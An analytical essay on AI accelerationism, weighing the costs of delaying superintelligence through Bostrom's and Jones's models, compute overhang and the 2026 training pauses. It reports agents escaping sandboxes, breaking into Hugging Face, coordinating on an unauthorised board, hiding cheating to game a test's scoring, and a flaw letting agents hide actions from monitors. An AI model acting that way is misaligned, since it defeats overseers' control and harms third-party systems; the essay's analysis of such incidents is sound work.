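Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, avoid the problem by expecting less of AI. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They think that it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

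They distinguish improvements in AI methods from useful products, and products from changes in people's habits. By playing against itself, a program called AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but needed more than two decades because a car can't learn by crashing repeatedly. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even popular products change work slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

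| | What they expect AI to do | Will people stay in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Help civilisation grow beyond the Earth | He doesn't insist on it |
| Andreessen | Help cure all diseases and run much of the world | Yes, because AI has no wants |
| Buterin | Surpass people as people surpassed monkeys | Only if they prepare |
| Cowen | Become very strong, while institutions adapt slowly | He thinks people should be agnostic |
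| Sutton | Reach superintelligence | No, unless they augment themselves |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transform the economy over decades | Yes |

The tension is greatest for Andreessen, who expects a great deal from AI and worries very little about control. Buterin, Sutton and Alexandr Wang of Meta expect at least as much but don't assume that people will stay in control. In late 2026, Wang wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving," and warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought a good future was possible, but probably not on the industry's "default path".

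Andreessen sometimes moves towards Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In April 2026 he discussed breakthroughs in AI that improves itself, but also argued that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because the world is messy and contains 8 billion people, according to a16z's summary, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). This position is more consistent, but it weakens the case for speed. If society will take decades to absorb AI, the cures will come slowly too, and a year's delay in developing new models matters less.

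The psychologist Steven Pinker also expects less from AI. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that one of them will eventually pass humans. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since about 2019. Pinker is right that nobody can deduce a drug's side effects by reasoning alone, but this limits how fast a system learns and doesn't stop it from overtaking people. Alexander assumes that the improvement will continue, as it has so far.

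### A machine without wants

Andreessen isn't worried because, he argues, evolution shaped animals to fight for survival but did not shape AI, which is mathematics that people own and control. The summary of the podcast *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) still describes AI as "best understood as code". He has a point, since there is no reason to assume that a machine would share an animal's greed or fear of death.

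In a 2023 reply to Andreessen, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who later interviewed Sutton, described AI as "potentially more powerful than any human" and noted that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down. A machine can also cause a disaster without wanting one, just as a chess program can beat you without wanting to win. If developers train a system to get results, it may get them in ways nobody intended, whether or not anything inside it resembles a desire.

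Andreessen fairly asked what would falsify the fear of AI. His own claim that people control AI is easier to test. If it were true, AI systems would stay where their developers put them, and the developers would know what the systems were doing, but neither was the case at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing unreleased models on cybersecurity problems, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Mowshowitz pieced together the dates in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

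- **9 July:** the agents began trying to get out.
- **11 to 13 July:** they operated inside Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an unknown intruder had broken in.
- **18 to 20 July:** OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI therefore took between nine and eleven days to find out what its own software had done.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the testing organisation METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

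The agents don't appear to have been after power. Soon after the attack, Marcus stressed in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system hadn't formed a goal of its own and was "just trying to cheat on a test". *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two long-standing advocates of technology in Breakthrough Journal, also finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Even if all three are right about this, and Andreessen is right that AI has no wants, the agents still disobeyed instructions, hid their cheating and broke into another company's computers. The incident is good evidence against inferring that AI won't escape our control because it has no wants. It isn't evidence that AI systems develop ambitions by themselves, and a sceptic can still reasonably doubt that they will.

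The attack was also less impressive than some descriptions suggested. The agents reached four accounts, and *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers thought the attack noisy and stoppable. The missing safeguards might have prevented it. Patel wrote a very popular version in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) criticizes that language, as did the neuroscientist Anil Seth, although Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) likewise dismisses a viral "sci-fi rendition" of the hack. In 2023, sceptics had compared AI risks to films to suggest that nothing of the sort would happen, but now they were making the comparison about descriptions of a real attack.

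Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. That fear is sensible, but it is no reason to ignore misalignment. Agents that can break into a company by mistake could also break into one for a criminal.

### Does alignment come by default?

Someone can also hold both beliefs by expecting superintelligence to share human aims, or at least obey. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". So they don't dismiss the risk, but they think other dangers are greater.

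Belrose and Pope call AI systems white boxes because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model. Nobody can do that with a human brain, so employers have to rely on pay, rules and persuasion, and most employees still behave well.

Pope had also argued against a scenario known as the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. People who fear it often cite human evolution, which produced brains that pursue their own aims, such as sex with contraception. Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide because it shaped brains only indirectly, through genes, whereas developers adjust the model itself. His essay won a $50,000 first prize in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

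*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. A person can hold a book in a language they can't read. Researchers are slowly learning to read these models, but the models keep getting more capable.

Some recent evidence favours Belrose and Pope. In autumn 2026, researchers claimed that individual neurons, the small units in a network, mostly have a single meaning that people can identify and label. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz thought the first reactions were overblown, but said the claim made his estimate of the difficulty "substantially lower". In April, Anthropic had reported that copies of its Claude model outperformed its human researchers on one narrow alignment problem, training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The copies could use a score to tell when they were improving on that problem, but there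 is no such score for finding out whether a clever system is hiding its aims.

Developers have also rated the danger from their own models as low. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. But a company that assesses its own product has an interest in the result. Anthropic's confidence also rested partly on limits to the model's abilities that a superintelligence would not have.

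OpenAI's newest models are evidence against the view that alignment comes by default. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised it to do, even though OpenAI had been trying to build a model that did. The company had already paused some of its training after earlier incidents.

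The episode is weaker evidence against the milder claim that developers can align AI if they work at it. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a valuable release because of it. Someone could reasonably expect better methods to fix this model and the next one. It is less certain that tests would catch a system clever enough to behave well only while people were watching.

### Would many systems keep one another in check?

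If AI is spread as widely as Verdon wants, people needn't trust any single superintelligence, because the others would restrain it.

Patel objects to this too, as reported in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*. He worries less about people playing AI systems off against one another than about AI systems doing it to people. The East India Company exploited rivalries among India's many competing provinces until it controlled the country, and a few hundred Spanish conquistadors took over an empire of 10 million.

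The Hugging Face attack gives some support to each side. The 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but hundreds cooperated once they could communicate, so running many copies of a model is a poor safeguard. But Hugging Face's own AI agents helped its staff detect the break-in, and an open-weight Chinese model helped them respond. Mowshowitz points out that the attackers still got what they were after. Since the attackers all came from one company, the episode doesn't settle how superintelligent systems from rival companies would behave. They might check one another, or decide they had more to gain from a deal.

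### Accepting the risk

Other accelerationists accept that the danger is real but want to go ahead anyway, because they think either that the benefits are worth it or that nobody can stop the technology. Both positions are consistent with expecting superintelligence, but neither is a reason to dismiss its risks.

Someone who says the gamble is worth taking needs at least a rough idea of the odds. Belrose and Pope's 1% would mean 80 million expected deaths. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Franzen, which would mean more than 800 million. The same benefits could justify the lower risk but not the higher one. Andreessen makes this defence hard to use by calling the fear unscientific, because he then has no estimate of the risk to weigh against the benefits.

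The people who would bear the risk also haven't agreed to it. Patients can accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation, but they expect the surgeon to ask first. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused the company and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

Andreessen has also argued that it is too late to prevent some of AI's dangers. In an extract on Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he grants that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he thinks a ban would be useless because AI is only mathematics and code, which are much easier to get than plutonium, and the "cat is obviously already out of the bag." This is true of models whose weights are already public, but not of a superintelligence, which nobody has built and which would probably need an enormous number of chips.

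Alexander accepts part of the argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he estimates that removing any single company would slow AI by less than 10%, since its researchers and computing power would go elsewhere. He still supports a coordinated slowdown, and agrees with Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, that there are good specific plans for one. So one company's inability to stop the race doesn't mean that a coordinated effort would fail. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, though a competitor could still release a model with the same fault.

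Even if superintelligence were unstoppable, that would be a reason to prepare for it, just as people board up their windows before a hurricane. Buterin's air filters and secure software make sense for someone who believes superintelligence can't be stopped, and so does spending more on alignment research.

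## How much is lost when AI is delayed?

If a superintelligence could end ordinary death, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 60 million more deaths, the number of people who die each year. If AI only brings better medicines, the loss is much smaller. A delay might also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely, and lowering that risk by less than one percentage point would usually outweigh even the larger loss.

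### Is delay a form of murder?

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder." This is true only if AI would have saved those people, if it would save more people than it put at risk, and if preventing a rescue is as bad as killing.

The loss depends on which AI is delayed. Andreessen's examples of preventable deaths include car crashes and pandemics, but pausing the training of a general-purpose frontier model needn't delay a self-driving car or a program that searches for antibiotics. A columnist in Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and hardly anyone does. But a general slowdown would probably delay some research as a side effect, as Buterin accepts, so the columnist's question doesn't refute Andreessen's argument.

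404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* turns the line into a claim about regulation, but Andreessen wrote about deceleration. Some regulation might speed up a cure, such as a rule that gave AI developers access to regulators' records of failed drugs. Some deaths could also be prevented without AI, since measles still kills people whom an existing vaccine would have protected.

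Philosophers disagree about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it can be. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The second man seems no better than the first. But the second man wants the boy dead and could save him without endangering anyone. A legislator who votes to delay an AI system because she thinks it might kill people differs from him in both respects.

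Andreessen could make a better argument by saying that someone who blocks a cure does more than fail to help, because other people were ready to provide it. Without that distinction, the charge of murder would also apply to every investor who put money into a cryptocurrency instead of a malaria vaccine, including Andreessen's own firm. Holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is close to killing. But if the lifeguard's boat might run over other swimmers, the verdict depends on how likely that was, so the charge of murder can't replace an estimate of the risk.

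### What a year of delay has to achieve

Let *m* be the share of people now alive who die in a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, so *m* is about 0.75%. Let *p* be the chance that launching a superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *p′* the chance that launching it a year later would. Assume, generously, that a successful launch would end ordinary death at once.

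If people launch now, a share 1 − *p* of them can expect to live on. If they wait, a share *m* die in the meantime and the rest face the new risk, so the share who live on is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p′*). Waiting is better if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p′*) > 1 − *p*

which, because *m* is small, is very nearly

*p* − *p′* > *m*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 20%, the right-hand side is 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut it only to 19.7%. In a world of 8.2 billion people, about 50 million people whom a successful launch would have saved would die during that year. Cutting the risk by 0.6 points would save about as many on average.

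| Risk if people launch now | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 74% |
| 5% | 0.71 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | Less than 1% |

The last column accounts for much of the disagreement about delay. Under these assumptions, Belrose and Pope, who put the risk of extinction at about 1%, should reject a one-year delay unless it removed about three quarters of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should accept the delay even if it reduced the risk only slightly. If the risk is below about 0.74%, a one-year delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely, so Andreessen's conclusion follows for anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero.

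This result depends mostly on the assumption that success ends ordinary death. Suppose instead that AI prevented a quarter of deaths and gave each person it saved another ten years. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person, so each life lost to the delay would count for a quarter as much as a life lost in the catastrophe. The cut in catastrophe risk needed to justify the delay would then fall from 0.6 percentage points to 0.6 × ¼ × ¼, or about 0.04.

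Slow clinical trials don't shrink the loss in the same way. If a cure needs eight years of trials and is invented a year later, patients still get it a year later. The delay harms those who die in the last year before the cure arrives, not those who die during the delay itself. The loss shrinks only if something else, such as a shortage of factories, would have held up the cure anyway.

Whether a delay is in someone's interest also depends on their age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so one who thought only of themselves should welcome a year's delay that cut a 20% risk by more than 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying should want a cut of at least 4.8 points.

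### Ten trillion lives a second

Counting future generations makes the estimated loss much larger. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If the people were instead minds run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

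*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) concludes that a utilitarian who counts all possible people should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, even though delay means that many possible people never live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is 10 million years, and Bostrom finds that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

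| Who counts, and what success brings | Smallest cut in a 20% risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| An 80-year-old, if ordinary death ends | 4.8 points |
| Everyone now alive, if ordinary death ends | 0.6 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old, if ordinary death ends | 0.06 points |
| Everyone now alive, if AI postpones a quarter of deaths by ten years | 0.04 points |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | 0.00000008 points |

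The reasoning behind the last row has an implication that is hard to accept: a thousand-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in a million, although everyone now alive would die waiting. Someone who doubts that merely possible people have a claim to exist will give that row little weight. But a person can care whether humanity continues without counting trillions of future lives, and even modest concern for the next few centuries moves the answer some way down the table.

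Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the choice would look different to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. If some of those people might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out that balance.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

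Bostrom objects to critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

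(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% limit is less alarming and less useful than it sounds. It compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an unlimited ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The limit also depends on the 1,400-year assumption, and would fall to about 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average life. Finally, the calculation treats a 3% chance of 1,400 years as slightly better than a certainty of 40, though Bostrom grants that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

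His more useful model asks how long to wait. The risk starts at *p₀* and safety work reduces it at a steady rate *r*, while people die at a yearly rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or none if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. Very slow safety progress favours launching at once, because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short delay, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come in between.

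But Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life. This rate is over three times the share of people who actually die in a year, since most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. The model therefore greatly overstates deaths in the first years of a delay. The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20%, using first his death rate and then the actual one.

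| Risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

In the second row, the correction lengthens the pause from eight months to more than a decade. The true figure would be a little under 11 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. This matters for accelerationists who cite the paper, because its case for short delays depends partly on a death rate that is too high for the years in question.

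Bostrom then considers factors that change the best length of delay. Discounting the future by 3% a year usually lengthens it, because the centuries AI might add to people's lives count for less. A much better quality of life after launch shortens it. So does giving extra weight to the worst off, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. A pause of some months or a few years would help most at that point, so he suggests developing the capability quickly and deploying it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He would base the launch date on test results, launching sooner if a system kept passing and later if it kept failing. OpenAI made that kind of decision when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

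Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead* (Haggstrom). His reading fits the part about moving quickly, but Bostrom also favours a pause just before the most dangerous step. A LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison as support for speed and forget how many moral and practical problems the calculation leaves out. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, but thought it worth finding out what it implies. He had planned a companion analysis for readers who want to minimise existential risk, but has said he may never write it.

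In an earlier model, individuals also have a reason to hurry. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He found that selfish people should accept even more risk, which is worrying if a handful of them end up making the decision.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Andreessen also values AI because it could make people rich. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has asked how large a chance of extinction that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, measures the benefit of a year's consumption *c* by the utility function

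*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

or *ū* + log *c* when γ is 1. The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year, or about $250,000 against $40,000.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to further growth. Jones finds that they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, a ratio equal to the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk.

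- **If γ is 1**, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total risk of about 33%.
- **If γ is 2**, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer, at a risk of about 4%.
- **If γ is 3**, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. The average American then shouldn't start at all, whichever of these values is right, because a year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption to them. Poorer people might reasonably disagree. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times annual consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, so that person would still gain from the gamble.

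Many economists use values of γ above 1. At γ = 2, with today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth would make it only a sixth better. The gain from longer lives has no such limit, because it comes from extra years rather than extra spending in each year. In a richer version of the model, Jones calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that would be worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year and a 1% death rate.

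| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10%, and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. So the serious case for taking large risks depends on medicine, and someone who mainly expects AI to make people richer should accept only small risks. Andreessen was right to focus his complaint about delay on saving lives rather than on abundance.

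In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, in line with Bostrom's conclusion in 2003. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The figure is this high because Jones makes society choose between using AI and never using it. If people could wait ten years and get the same long lives with less danger, they would lose only ten years of those benefits by refusing now. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

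### The missing measurement

Each break-even figure here is the amount by which a delay would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile, but none of the models measures whether a delay would lower it that much. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk and tries different rates. Jones leaves safety research out, though he says it might justify waiting, and he describes the yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up". He later wrote a paper on how much to spend on reducing the danger, which *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) cites.

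If delaying AI by a year cut the risk of human extinction from 20% to 19%, even someone who cared only about people now alive, and who expected AI to end death from disease and old age, should support the delay. But if developers did much the same work that year as they would have done anyway, tens of millions of people would lose their chance of a cure with no reduction in risk. If the delay let a more reckless developer catch up, even more people could die.

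## Is faster AI progress safer than slower progress?

Faster progress would be safer if the main danger came from idle computing power or from lingering in a risky period, but slower progress would be safer if it came from building each new system in a hurry. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, used the time to repair faults and kept their lead. This favours a modest slowdown by the leading companies, though nobody has tried a pause of a year or more.

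### Would a pause end in a leap?

In his February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman argued that it would be safest for very capable AI to arrive soon and then improve gradually. If it arrived later, chips would be more plentiful, and developers could go from the first such system to far stronger ones before anyone had adapted. AI researchers call this unused computing capacity an overhang. Belrose used the argument against a moratorium in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", written that September for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

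The size of the leap after a pause depends on how fast computing power grows during it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the performance of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. If governments banned larger training runs for two years while companies kept building clusters at that rate, the best cluster would end up about 6.25 times as powerful (2.5 × 2.5), and the first run after the ban could use all of it.

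Developers would have had the same cluster on the same day without the pause, so the pause doesn't make the eventual system more powerful. People lose the chance to learn from the models that would have come in between, but researchers get two more years with the models they already have. Overhang is a reason not to pause only if people would have learned more from the missing models than they learn from the extra time.

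Limiting hardware as well makes the leap smaller. Pilz and colleagues found that companies got about half of the growth from more chips and half from better ones, each contributing a factor of about 1.6 a year. The last column below also assumes that better algorithms triple what a chip can do each year, roughly the rate the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

| What companies may do during a two-year pause | Leap from hardware alone | Leap including algorithms |
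|---|---|---|
| Add chips and use better ones | 6.25 times | 56 times |
| Only replace old chips, one for one, with better ones | 2.6 times | 23 times |
| Install no new chips | None | 9 times |

A complete freeze on chips removes the hardware overhang but not the algorithmic one, and inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let the largest training run grow fourfold a year while clusters kept growing 2.5-fold, developers would take about four years to close the 6.25-fold gap.

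Altman's later plans fit his argument badly. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. More chips would make a sudden leap easier once very capable AI arrived.

OpenAI kept its chips in use when it restricted its own research in 2026. On 7 August the company confined work on Astra, its most capable model, to high-security research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total computing power for reinforcement learning dropped by only about 2%. Researchers kept experimenting on models that the restrictions didn't cover, and probably kept improving their algorithms. A limit on only the strongest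 models might therefore leave fewer chips idle than Belrose feared, but it would also slow progress less than its supporters hope.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Belrose also argued that alignment research advances by trial and error on real systems, so a pause would leave researchers working on outdated ones. In her view, the years before large language models were effectively a pause, when people theorised about alignment with nothing suitable to test and achieved little. Similarly, Altman argued that companies should release systems step by step so that everyone could learn from each one before the next arrived.

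Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people well, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. Today's models can do both, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

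Belrose's premise now supports a slowdown, because researchers have models whose misbehaviour they can learn from and too little time to study them. But if more capable systems fail in new ways, a very long pause would eventually leave researchers studying models too simple to show those failures. The premise is therefore a better argument for several short delays than for one long one.

Anthropic's experience shows both the value and the risks of learning from use. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. But the owners of the computers hadn't agreed to take part, and a more capable model could have done so much damage that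 nobody would have been able to learn from it.

Some people want faster progress because they hope AI will do the safety research. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, though it concedes that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Early evidence is mixed. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results, partly because the results contributed nothing new. Two papers are a small sample, but agents like these seem better suited to finding security flaws than to working out how to align a superintelligence, and companies can use them to look for flaws during a pause.

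### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies slowed some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic later delayed its next model even though no new incident had occurred.

| Company and start | What it paused | How long | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Isolated risky work and widened its monitoring |
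| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training, with some still on hold at the end of August | Added live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Repaired newly found flaws and barred internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 issues |

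A sandbox is a sealed environment for running untrusted software. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet-connected tools, then decided case by case what could safely restart. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a large training run resumed on 28 August.

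OpenAI also installed detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alarm concerns a critical boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which is a lot for one company to give up while its competitors don't.

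These measures didn't prevent the next escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

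In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

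Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. OODA Loop reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning. But Gizmodo reports that those moves began in early April, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so the pause can't have been their only cause.

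The November delay was larger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining to January and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready by then. The figure of 18,000 repairs is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were dangerous.

### Did competitors catch up?

A pause could hand the lead to a more careless developer, but there is little sign that the 2026 pauses did. In mid-November, Mowshowitz listed the newest models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had paused, were still first and second, with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 61.

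Google was close behind and kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says Google claims first place for Neon on a separate index of coding agents. Google must have started work on at least some of these models before the pauses, so their success doesn't show that Google gained from the pauses. Anthropic's longer delay had also only just begun.

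A delay matters more when the lead is small. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. If the lead over China is that long, short pauses threaten a company's position more than its country's. But a two-year American pause could use up even a 12-month lead by its halfway point.

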